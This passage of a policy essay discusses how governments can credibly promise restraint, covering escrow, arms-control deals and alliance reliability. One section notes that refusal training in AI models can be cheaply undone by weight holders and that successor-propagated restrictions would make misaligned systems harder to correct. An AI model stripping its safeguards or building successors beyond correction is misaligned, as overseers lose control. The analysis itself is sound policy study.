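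The experiments don't show that reducible costs are always best. When the cost was zero under every scheme, the average answers still ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording must have affected them. Part of the rise for reducible costs may come from their low starting point. The experiments also concerned threats, and Yoder's argument gives good reason to doubt that the results carry over to promises of restraint.

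Participants were more impressed by a high sunk cost even though the question didn't indicate whether a bluffer would have paid it too. If negotiators react the same way, an exploiter could win their trust just by spending a lot of money. Negotiators may also ignore a signal that deserves attention. In earlier games that Quek ran for real money in 2016, players with more resolve were more likely to sink costs, as theory predicts, but opponents were equally likely to give way whether or not a player had sunk costs.

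### When the prize is very large

Patell and Guest argue that sunk costs can't demonstrate restraint if advanced AI offers a decisive advantage over every rival. In their model, the United States sends a signal, and its rival decides whether to start a war before the advantage arrives. If there is no war, the United States gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Suppose the United States would lose 10 in the war. A restrained government would give up as much as 10 to avoid it. An aggressive government would give up as much as 10 plus the value of domination. If domination is worth 20, the limits are 10 and 30, as in the institute example. If it is worth 1,000, the aggressive government would give up as much as 1,010, so it could match any concession a restrained one would make. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Patell and Guest allow that a large sacrifice might help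 indirectly, because voters could be angrier about a broken promise if they had already given up a lot for it.

A penalty for attacking works differently, because a large enough one restrains even an aggressive government. But accepting the penalty normally reveals nothing about a government's motives, since even an aggressive one would rather never attack than fight a war now. It would refuse only if it considered leaving its advantage unused worse than war.

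The same is true of the chips in the neutral country. If the exploiter had no designs on other countries, it would lose 26 rather than 35 by moving them, and it would agree. The government would be safe from attack without learning whether its rival was restrained. An early concession can therefore be valuable even if it shows nothing about intentions, as long as it limits what the other side can do or gain. But that limit must still hold when the promise falls due, which raises practical difficulties.

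### Escrow

Patell and Guest's most developed proposal is escrow, in which an independent third party holds valuable assets and returns them only if the United States keeps its promise. The deposit is a reducible cost and could in principle be as large as necessary.

They admit that it is hard to say when the United States should get the deposit back, because it could attack the day after getting it back. They propose a deposit that the United States can use while someone else holds it. For example, it could keep a large number of AI chips abroad indefinitely and run them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them after an attack. Alternatively, the holder could return the deposit a set time after AI reached some milestone, which would at least give rivals time to catch up or negotiate.

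The size of the deposit is a harder problem. A sum large enough to restrain an aggressive government may be politically impossible, and AI-driven growth could make today's fortune trivial. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Chips also age quickly, so the United States would have to keep sending new ones. The United States might also use its new power to take the deposit back by force. If the holder could destroy the assets as soon as an attack began, the United States would have to strike the holder and the victim at the same time, but perhaps even that difficulty wouldn't deter it.

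### Foreclosing an option

A government could also try to make exploitation impossible, or at least very difficult, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI systems that lack the abilities needed to dominate other countries, or that refuse to use them even when their operators ask. A rival that was sure of this would have no reason to attack, whatever it thought of American motives.

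It is hard to be sure that AI systems will refuse to help build weapons. Developers can't yet make them refuse reliably, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse. A rival would have to inspect the systems it knows about and confirm that no secret ones exist. Inspecting AI systems would still not be enough, because a model that helps only with ordinary science could contribute to weapons that work without it, or help build a successor with no such restrictions. Developers might try to make each generation pass the restrictions on to the next, but that would make it harder to correct a system that had picked up the wrong goals.

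Some narrower restrictions look more practical. Patell and Guest discuss weapons that fire only in response to an attack, which would have to make up most of a country's arsenal and be very hard to fool. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Even so, they regard escrow and weapons of this kind as far outside normal security policy. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept them today, and they don't claim that it should.

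Patell and Guest's proposals for the near future are more modest. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that define how developers want their AI systems to behave. Because officials could delete the passage later, it would mostly be evidence of what the government values now. A public procedure for changing the text would make it harder to delete the passage quietly. The Defense Department could also declare that it would use secret AI-derived weapons only in response to aggression. Patell and Guest acknowledge that adversaries might take this declaration as a sign that such weapons are coming and speed up their own programmes.

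## What happened when arms-control deals traded action now for promises later?

Escrow for AI chips is still only a proposal, but governments have often given up weapons, or the means to make them, in exchange for promises due later. An agreement is front-loaded if one side delivers most of its part before the other does. People often conclude from such deals that the side that moves first gets cheated.

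The first mover's risk depends partly on reversibility, meaning how quickly and cheaply each side can undo what it has done. Suppose a country agrees to scrap weapons worth 60 to it in return for benefits worth 90. If it scraps them all first and the other side never pays, it loses 60. If they split the exchange into six equal rounds, it loses at most 10 before it can stop. If it could rebuild the weapons for 5, it would lose only about 5 from a broken promise, but the other side would gain very little from the scrapping.

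### The INF Treaty

On 8 December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. They had three years from June 1988 to destroy their existing stocks of these missiles.

The Soviet Union had more than twice as many missiles covered by the INF Treaty as the United States. Richter, in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, explains that the negotiators therefore required both sides to reach the same limits at each stage, even though this meant cuts of different sizes. After 29 months, for example, each side's deployed launchers for intermediate-range missiles were limited to missiles carrying a total of 171 warheads. The Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads, so the limit allowed deployed launchers for 57 SS-20s.

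The two governments first exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them. In July and August 1988, inspectors visited about 160 sites and generally found the lists accurate. Inspectors later watched crews crush, burn, blow up or cut apart the missiles. Each side could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. In March 1989, officials at the Soviet plant in Votkinsk refused to let the Americans X-ray three railway wagons because the two sides hadn't yet agreed that the scanner was ready. The US secretary of state complained, experts met for five days, and the scanner went into use.

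By the end of May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles (1,846 Soviet and 846 American) and carried out more than 600 inspections. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,000 missiles in the first year and the United States only about 330, but the United States still completed its part. Neither side had to destroy the nuclear warheads, which were removed from the missiles first, so part of each concession was easy to reverse.

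The treaty also permanently banned new missiles of this kind, but the right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, US intelligence later concluded that Russia had secretly begun developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. Russia tested it from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, which the treaty allowed for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Together, the tests helped Russia develop a mobile, ground-launched missile with a banned range.

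The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and accused it publicly in 2014. Russia at first wouldn't acknowledge the missile, then admitted it existed but said it flew less than 480 kilometres. In January 2019 Russian diplomats offered to put it on display. The Americans insisted that Russia destroy it and argued that nobody can tell how far a missile flies by looking at its canister. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

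The departure of the inspectors probably doesn't explain the breach. After 1991 their short-notice visits only confirmed that former missile sites stayed closed, so they could easily have missed a new missile under development elsewhere. American intelligence detected the missile anyway. The treaty's commission for settling disputes met in 2016 and 2017 without result, and the United States never found a way to make Russia give the missile up.

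### The Agreed Framework

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme at once and dismantle it later. The frozen facilities included a working reactor, two larger reactors under construction and an unfinished plant for extracting plutonium, according to KEDO, the international consortium that carried out much of the deal. In return the United States promised to arrange two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making weapons, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. According to NTI, a US nuclear security non-profit, the first 150,000 tonnes of oil were due by October 1995 and the reactors by 2003.

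Each side delayed part of what it had agreed to do. North Korea didn't have to accept full inspections until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. The United States would not hand over the reactors' key components until North Korea explained its past nuclear activities, which International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors had questioned since 1992. In the State Department's *State Dept Daily Briefing 071598* (1998), a spokesman stressed this condition and acknowledged that North Korea still hadn't met it. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reports that the United States had also pledged a nuclear security guarantee as North Korea complied with inspections.

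The freeze held for several years. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's audit office, found that the IAEA was confident that work at five facilities had stopped. But North Korea wouldn't let the agency monitor its liquid nuclear waste. It also refused to say where it had put components intended for the unfinished reactors, according to the summary in the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 15 July, 1998* (1998). Inspectors could therefore confirm the freeze and identify where North Korea was obstructing them.

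Diamond (1998), in *N. Korea Warns On Nuclear Freeze Halts DOE Cleanup at Yongbyon*, reported that North Korea also objected to late oil deliveries, reactor delays and continuing American sanctions, and threatened to reopen the frozen sites. These complaints were harder to settle by inspection. The agreement called 2003 a "target date" for the reactors, so missing it wasn't clearly a breach. Both countries had also promised to reduce trade barriers without specifying by how much.

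The Agreed Framework collapsed over a uranium programme that the monitors at the frozen sites were not there to look for. Joel Wit, who coordinated the American side of the agreement until 2000, said that officials knew from 1998 that North Korea was cheating on uranium, according to the Wikipedia entry *Agreed Framework*. In October 2002 the United States confronted North Korea about the programme, then stopped supplying oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted its reactor within months and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The light-water reactors it had been promised were never finished.

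Both sides were partly at fault. North Korea moved first and was partly justified in complaining about delays, but it was also secretly breaking the spirit of the deal and probably its letter. The freeze was still useful despite the outcome, because for eight years North Korea made no new plutonium at these sites and never completed the two larger reactors. But it had kept the buildings and the spent fuel, so it could reverse the freeze within months.

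### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, although Russia controlled the codes for launching them. Ukraine agreed to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons, and Russia, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum of assurances in Budapest on 5 December 1994. Ukraine had sent the last warheads to Russia by June 1996. In return, it received fuel for its power stations and American money for dismantling missiles, as well as the assurances.

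In the United Nations' *Memorandum on security assurances in connection with Ukraine’s accession to the Treaty* (1994), the three governments reaffirm that they will respect Ukraine's borders and not use force or economic coercion against it. They also promise to seek help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffers or faces aggression involving nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arise. The text has no end date, no means of enforcement and no promise to defend Ukraine. Euromaidan Press (2014) noted that it fell short of the security guarantees Ukraine had wanted. Russia could also veto any Security Council action against it.

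Some of these clauses are easier to judge than others. The memorandum forbids economic pressure "designed to subordinate" Ukraine to another country's interests, so a breach depends on motive. When Russia cut off gas supplies in January 2006, it could call this a price dispute. The promise to respect Ukraine's borders is clear, and Russia visibly broke it by annexing Crimea in 2014. President Putin argued that the revolution in Kyiv might have created a new state to which Russia had promised nothing. The argument was weak, but no tribunal was responsible for ruling on it.

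The Budapest Memorandum didn't commit the United States or Britain to fight for Ukraine, so they didn't break it by refusing to. Partly because it lacked that commitment, Ukraine has been asking for binding guarantees since at least March 2022, when it raised them in talks with Russia in Istanbul.

This was an extreme case of a front-loaded deal. Once Ukraine had given up its warheads it couldn't get them back, and Russia could still send its army across the border at any time. It's less certain that keeping the warheads would have made Ukraine safer. Ukraine would have had to gain control of them, maintain them at great expense and resist pressure from Washington and Moscow while its economy was collapsing.

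### Libya

On 19 December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. In January 2004 American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. A ship took away much more in March. Libya had no nuclear weapons and was still far from making one.

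Libya received much of what it had hoped for. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions in 2004 and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006. But in March 2011, after an uprising began, a coalition soon led by NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces under a UN mandate to protect civilians. Rebels killed him that October.

The public statements of 2003 offered Libya better relations but did not promise to protect Gaddafi from a rebellion or from foreign intervention in one, so NATO's intervention broke no specific clause. This made little difference to other governments with nuclear programmes. Within days of the first air strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament had been a way to prepare the country for attack.

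Libya hadn't been entirely honest either. After the war, its new authorities declared several hundred chemical munitions that Gaddafi had concealed from inspectors. It was easy to verify that the centrifuge equipment had been removed, but much harder to show that nothing else remained in a country that size.

### The Iran nuclear deal

Iran concluded its nuclear deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union on 14 July 2015. It agreed to cut its centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104. For 15 years it could keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the form centrifuges use, and could enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent, compared with the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb. That December Iran shipped roughly 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and it filled the core of its reactor at Arak with concrete. On 16 January 2016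 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the required steps, and the United States and the EU lifted their main nuclear sanctions the same day.

Iran had acted first, but it received sanctions relief within hours of the inspectors' report. The relief was a weak reward because it had to continue day after day, and much of the American relief depended on waivers that the president had to renew every few months. On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was withdrawing from the deal, and by November it had reimposed the sanctions.

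In regular reports, the IAEA had found Iran within the deal's central limits, apart from two occasions in 2016 when its stock of heavy water slightly exceeded 130 tonnes. The day after Trump's announcement, the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, repeated that Iran was carrying out its commitments. Trump objected mainly that the limits would expire and that the deal didn't cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. More inspections wouldn't have met these objections, because Trump was objecting to what Iran could do while complying.

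Verified compliance therefore didn't save the agreement. It showed the other governments that Iran was keeping its commitments, but it couldn't give a new American president a reason to stay in the deal. The European governments tried to preserve trade with Iran, but most large companies were more afraid of losing access to the American market than the Iranian one. A treaty approved by the Senate might have been harder to leave, although Trump also withdrew from the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved.

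Iran stayed within the limits for about another year. In July 2019 it went over the cap of 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, which contains about 203 kilograms of uranium, and in April 2021 it began enriching to 60 per cent. By 13 June 2025 it had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium, according to IAEA figures in Radio Farda's *آژانس*. That was nearly fifty times what the deal allowed. The stock included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

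Iran could therefore take back most of its concession, but only over several years, and doing so gave its enemies a reason to attack. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its separate duty to cooperate with inspectors over undeclared nuclear material. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The Iranian outlet Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026) reproduces what it describes as an IAEA report on what followed. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September 2025 the two sides agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. Britain, France and Germany had meanwhile used a clause in the 2015 deal to bring back UN sanctions.

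A second war began on 28 February 2026. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Inspectors could visit the Bushehr power station that month, but no other site. In its report of 13 November, eleven years after the deal, the agency urged Iran to accept "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return. These were small actions that the agency could check, and they might also improve the atmosphere for a wider agreement.

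Nobody outside Iran can now say where all its uranium is, and the last precise figure for the stockpile is from the day the bombing started. Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day. The attack prevented the visit, and the International Atomic Energy Agency still doesn't know the plant's exact location, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). The agency can't rule out that uranium has been diverted to weapons, but that isn't evidence that this has happened.

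### After New START

New START, which the American and Russian presidents signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020, well before the limits ended, because of the pandemic and never resumed (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). In 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the limits.

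The New START treaty was due to expire on 5 February 2026. Putin offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump wanted a larger agreement that included China, which refuses to negotiate while its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia, according to Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). The United States thus gave up a modest, immediate limit in the hope of a larger agreement that China had shown no interest in joining.

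The American position had some merit. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. He pointed to China's build-up and to Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START didn't cover. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that Russia had also stopped the required data exchanges in 2023. Putin was therefore offering another year of limits without the inspections that had once made them easy to trust.

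In February, American and Russian negotiators agreed that new arms talks needed to start quickly, and their militaries restored a channel that had been closed since 2021. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a successor. Those six months ended in August. DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, reported that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that talks should have begun "yesterday".

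In November, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen, agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, according to Blinova (2026) in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A country could accept both statements and still double its arsenal. New START's expiry broke no promise, because the treaty ended on the date its parties had agreed, but they had put off negotiating a replacement until after it expired.

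### Does the side that moves first get cheated?

Ukraine is the clearest case for the claim. Iran also fits if leaving a non-binding deal counts as cheating. Libya fits only if its government had received an implied promise of safety, and North Korea was itself cheating. The Soviet Union destroyed far more missiles than the United States in the INF Treaty's first year, but Russia later broke the ban.

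| Bargain | Which side delivered most first? | How easily could it undo its part? | How easily could the other side undo its part? | What went wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Neither, though the Soviet Union cut faster | Only by building new missiles | Only by building new missiles | Russia secretly built a banned missile |
| Agreed Framework | North Korea | Within months | It could stop the oil at once | Hidden uranium work and late deliveries |
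| Budapest Memorandum | Ukraine | Almost impossible | At once | Russia broke a clear clause |
| Libya's disarmament | Libya | Only over years | It could restore sanctions quickly | A war that no clause covered |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran, by a short time | Partly, over years | The president could restore sanctions by order | The US withdrew despite verified compliance |

How easily each side could reverse its part of the deal explains these outcomes somewhat better than who acted first. Ukraine and Iran were vulnerable because the other side could reverse its part much more easily than they could. Each INF party would have had to build new missiles to reverse its part, and that takes years and is hard to hide completely. Both also still had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither was helpless if the other cheated, whereas Ukraine and Libya had no comparable protection.

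A party that has to give up something permanently is safer if what it gets in return can't be taken back. North Korea had already burned the oil it received, so the United States couldn't reclaim it, and the same was true of the fuel Ukraine used in its power stations. Respect for a border and access to banks are also valuable, but the other side has to keep providing them.

Making every concession reversible wouldn't solve the problem. North Korea could easily undo its freeze, which let it retaliate when deliveries were late but also gave the United States good reason to keep worrying. A pause in training an AI model would be similar, since the developer could usually resume in a day. Publishing a model's weights, however, is practically irreversible. Because of the commitment problem, an agreement that trades a permanent sacrifice for a temporary favour leaves one side badly exposed, even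 if both sides are honest when they sign it.

Better checking would have helped in some of these cases more than in others. Inspectors with wider access might have found North Korea's uranium programme or Libya's hidden munitions earlier. More inspectors would not have changed the outcome in Crimea or the American withdrawal from the Iran deal, because everyone knew what had happened. The INF breach involved both problems, since the United States needed years to establish what Russia was doing and then couldn't reverse it. A negotiator who sees only a verification problem may ask for more inspectors when the deal needs a penalty, or a benefit that would make the other side want to continue.

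### What five cases can't prove

In four of these five deals, one side clearly delivered first, and three of those four ended with that side invaded, overthrown or back under sanctions. If the four were a random sample of all such deals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of such endings would run from about 19 to 99 per cent. The real uncertainty is greater because the sample isn't random. These deals are famous partly because most of them ended badly.

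Governments also tend to demand elaborate inspections from countries they already distrust. If deals with elaborate inspections collapse more often, this may be because the parties were hostile from the start. Nobody knows what would have happened without the deals. North Korea might have had a large arsenal by 2000, or Libya might have abandoned a failing programme anyway.

Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up their Soviet warheads and received almost the same assurances as Ukraine, in Budapest on the same day. Russia has since invaded Ukraine but neither of the other two. The wording of the assurances can't explain the difference, which probably has more to do with each country's later relations with Moscow.

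Larger studies can separate these influences better. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), the political scientist Page Fortna analysed how long peace lasted after ceasefires in wars between states since 1946. She controlled for other influences, such as how decisively one side had won and how heavy the war's toll had been. Peace lasted longer after stronger agreements, which included measures such as demilitarised zones, peacekeepers, explicit guarantees from outside powers or joint commissions to settle disputes. This is good evidence that the design of an agreement affects its survival. But the finding may not carry over fully to arms control, because soldiers entering a demilitarised zone are far easier to detect than a hidden centrifuge.

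## How often do allies keep their promises, and what makes them believable?

A defensive alliance is close to a pure deferred promise. One state promises to help another if someone attacks it, and has no obligation until then. States have made hundreds of these promises since 1815, and wars have tested enough of them for scholars to count how often allies kept their word. This is a much better sample than five famous arms-control deals, although the counts differ widely.

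### Between a quarter and three quarters

The first counts found that allies honoured only about a quarter of alliances in wartime. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, gives Sabrosky's figure as 27 per cent (20 in a footnote) and Siverson and King's as 23 per cent.

Both studies measured whether a state joined its ally's war, but many treaties don't require that. Some oblige the parties only to consult in a crisis or not to attack each other, and others apply only to certain enemies or regions. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) therefore checked whether a war had triggered any obligation under the treaty's terms and whether the ally then did what it had promised. On that basis, states honoured their alliances 74.5 per cent of the time.

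An invented example shows how much this can change the result. Suppose members of 100 alliances go to war and their allies fight alongside them in 25 cases, so the older method gives 25 per cent. Suppose also that 40 of the treaties don't cover the war in question, though the ally fought in five of those cases anyway. Another 30 are non-aggression pacts, and 25 of those allies refrained from attacking their partner. The remaining 30 promise armed help, which 20 allies gave. Allies therefore kept 45 of the 60 promises that applied, so the same behaviour now gives 75 per cent.

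Berkemeier and Fuhrmann extended this approach to 2003 in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) and found that allies kept their commitments only 50 per cent of the time, and markedly less often after 1945. A newer study, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, puts the figure at about two thirds over two hundred years.

| Study | Wars covered | What counts as keeping the promise | Share kept |
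|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Joining the ally's war | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1945 | Doing what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty required | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816–2003 | Joining the ally's war | 41% |
| *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* | About 200 years | Doing what the treaty required, with updated data | About 67% |

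Much of the remaining disagreement concerns the years after 1945. Storm says that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data imply the United States hasn't honoured a single alliance commitment since then, which is odd because most of its alliances have lasted. One reason is that help short of war doesn't count as honouring a commitment. When China shelled the Taiwanese-held island of Kinmen in 1958, American warships escorted supply convoys most of the way there, and the United States sent Taiwan new air-to-air missiles. Taiwan kept the island, but the United States never joined the fighting.

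It can also be hard to tell whether a promise applied. The United States and Pakistan both belonged to a South-East Asian pact, but the United States had limited its own duty to cases of communist aggression, so the pact did not oblige it to help when India attacked in 1971. A separate 1959 agreement did commit it to Pakistan's defence, so a scholar who checks only the pact will miss a broken promise.

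Large alliances are also harder to count. If someone attacks a member of a twenty-state alliance and nobody helps, a scholar can record one broken alliance or nineteen unreliable allies. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* attributes the low post-war figure for multilateral alliances to a small number of closely related cases. The fall after 1945 may be real, but there are too few wars to show that modern allies are generally unreliable. A reasonable estimate for the whole period is that allies kept their promises between half and three quarters of the time.

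### Which promises get tested?

All these studies count an alliance only after a war has begun. But an aggressor that can choose its victim will prefer one whose allies are likely to stay out of the war, so weak promises are tested more often than strong ones.

Suppose there are 80 strong alliances, which the allies would honour 90 per cent of the time, and 20 weak ones, which they would honour 30 per cent of the time. Aggressors test 5 per cent of the strong alliances and 40 per cent of the weak ones. They therefore test four strong alliances and eight weak ones, and on average the allies come to help in six of the twelve cases. The wartime record shows allies keeping their promises 50 per cent of the time, although the average reliability of all 100 alliances is 78 per cent.

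Nobody knows how reliable the untested alliances are or can work out the true correction without knowing that. Aggressors also sometimes challenge firm alliances. In 1914 Germany went to war with Russia even though it expected that this would also mean war with France.

States are also selective about what they sign. If breaking a treaty would hurt a government, it has reason to stay out of treaties it doesn't expect to keep, so the alliances that do exist should be fairly reliable. Leeds made this argument in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003). Using treaties made between 1816 and 1944, she found that changes in a state's power, or in how it makes policy, were strong predictors of a broken alliance, as one would expect from the power-shift and type-shift problems.

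Leeds also found that major powers and non-democracies were more likely to break their promises. Nieman and Gibler dispute the finding about democracy and argue that a state's reliability depends on its strategic surroundings. If Leeds is right about major powers, promises between Washington and Beijing start with a higher risk of being broken.

### What allies do in advance

Allies rarely rely on a promise alone. The political scientist James Morrow asked in 2000 why they write their promises down, given that no court will enforce them. Part of his answer was that a public text lets everyone see what the allies agreed to, so a government that backs out faces worse consequences. But negotiators can also include terms that let a government avoid helping. In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast list several that the United States put into its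 post-war treaties, including geographical limits and the right to decide for itself how much help to give.

Joint planning is harder to fake. Leeds and colleagues studied alliances from 1816 to 2000. States whose treaties required a lot of peacetime military coordination were 23 per cent less likely to become the target of a militarised dispute than states whose treaties required little, according to Rice University's *Allies' military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015). Part of the difference may arise because governments that already intend to help are more willing to plan together. But planning also makes the promise easier to keep, because an army that has practised reaching its ally's border can get there sooner, and with fewer losses, than one that starts planning after the invasion.

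### Tripwires

Stationing troops in the ally's country is a still larger commitment. A tripwire force is too small to affect the fighting much, but the deaths of its soldiers are supposed to draw their government into the war. Thomas Schelling's example was the American garrison in West Berlin, about 7,000 soldiers whom the Soviet army could easily have overrun. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote in 1966, and he thought no American government could leave their deaths unanswered, so the garrison was a way for the United States to tie its hands.

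Reiter and Poast think governments expect too much of such forces, partly because the public may not demand revenge after an attack. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually brought its troops home. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 people, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent.

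An aggressor may also hope to win before help arrives. In March 1949 Kim Il Sung, the leader of North Korea, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there, and Kim said up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000. Stalin turned him down. By September the North Koreans estimated that 500 to 2,400 Americans remained. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim assured him that it would be over within days.

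Reiter and Poast don't claim that the withdrawal alone caused the war. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in the meantime, and the communists had won in China. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, gave a speech that seemed to leave South Korea outside the American defence line. Many people have blamed him for the war, but Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed the speech as a "smokescreen", and Stalin went on worrying about American intervention. The United States intervened within days of the invasion, without a treaty requiring it to, but the prospect of its help hadn't prevented the war.

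The Berlin case is less clear than Schelling thought. Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, so Reiter and Poast conclude that the garrison had nothing to deter. But the garrison may be one reason nobody drew up a plan. In their other main case, they claim that a large British force in Belgium would have deterred Germany in 1914. This is necessarily speculative, but it has some support from Alfred von Schlieffen, who drew up the German war plan and wrote in 1912 that the march through Belgium would be very difficult if the English army was there.

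### Do dead soldiers raise support for war?

In *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?*, Ward and Musgrave (2018) asked 1,200 Americans to each compare five pairs of imaginary invasions, which varied randomly in 15 features.

| Feature of the scenario | Compared with | Change in support for intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands or tens of thousands of US troops in the victim's country | No troops | About +3 points |
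| An alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | About +5 points |
| Several thousand US casualties expected | Several hundred | About −8 points |
| More than 10,000 US casualties expected | Several hundred | About −17 points |
| Intervention will probably fail | Will almost certainly succeed | About −15 points |

A force of a few thousand had about the same effect as one of tens of thousands. Nobody attacked the American troops in these scenarios, so the experiment didn't test what happens when soldiers die. Musgrave and Ward's *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) describes two later experiments in which attacks on troops overseas raised support for escalation only modestly, apparently more from a wish for revenge than from concern about reputation. They concluded in *The tripwire effect* (2023) that the effect is "at best, far weaker" than many analysts and policymakers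 assume.

Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, found a much larger effect in a different setting. Their participants read about a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. Among those who read that the Chinese had attacked and killed an American pilot, 64 per cent were willing to use force to support American claims, compared with 40 per cent of those who read about no attack. A pilot's death in an accidental collision between the two sides also made people more willing to escalate, but a death in a storm on a routine patrol didn't.

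Both sets of results can be right. Dafoe and colleagues asked about the country's own claims, and supporting some use of force after a pilot's death is very different from supporting a war for an ally that might cost 10,000 lives. Leaders also have some control over public anger, so those who want to stay out can play down the attack. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues the opposite, that nationalism lets even a small force tie its government's hands. The experimental evidence suggests that a tripwire makes some response more likely but falls well short of guaranteeing a war.

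Reiter and Poast recommend sending enough troops to change the outcome of the first battles. A force of that size protects the ally even if the aggressor doubts that reinforcements will follow. They suggest that an ally with a strong army can provide this force itself if it receives generous military aid.

### Abandonment and entrapment

The weaker state in an alliance usually fears abandonment, meaning that its patron won't come when needed. The patron fears entrapment, meaning that its ally will drag it into a war it doesn't want. Measures that ease one fear tend to worsen the other, because a state that is certain of rescue is freer to take risks.

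Suppose that without any promise, a small state faces a 10 per cent yearly chance of an unprovoked attack and a 1 per cent chance of starting a war itself. A firm promise from its patron would cut the chance of attack to 4 per cent but raise the chance of the state starting a war to 6 per cent, because the state would grow bolder. With a vague promise, the chances would be 6 per cent and 2 per cent. The patron wants as few wars as possible, so it will prefer the vague promise, which brings the total to 8 per cent rather than 10. The small state worries mainly about being attacked, so it will ask for the firm promise.

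American policy on Kinmen followed this logic. The US treaty with Taiwan named only the main island and the nearby Pescadores, and left other territory to later agreement. President Eisenhower wanted China to think that he might fight for Kinmen, but he didn't want Taiwan's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, to count on it, because Chiang still hoped to reconquer the mainland. Governments can also manage the two fears by making a treaty's terms more precise or integrating their armies more closely, as Leppo describes in *Crafting Commitment*.

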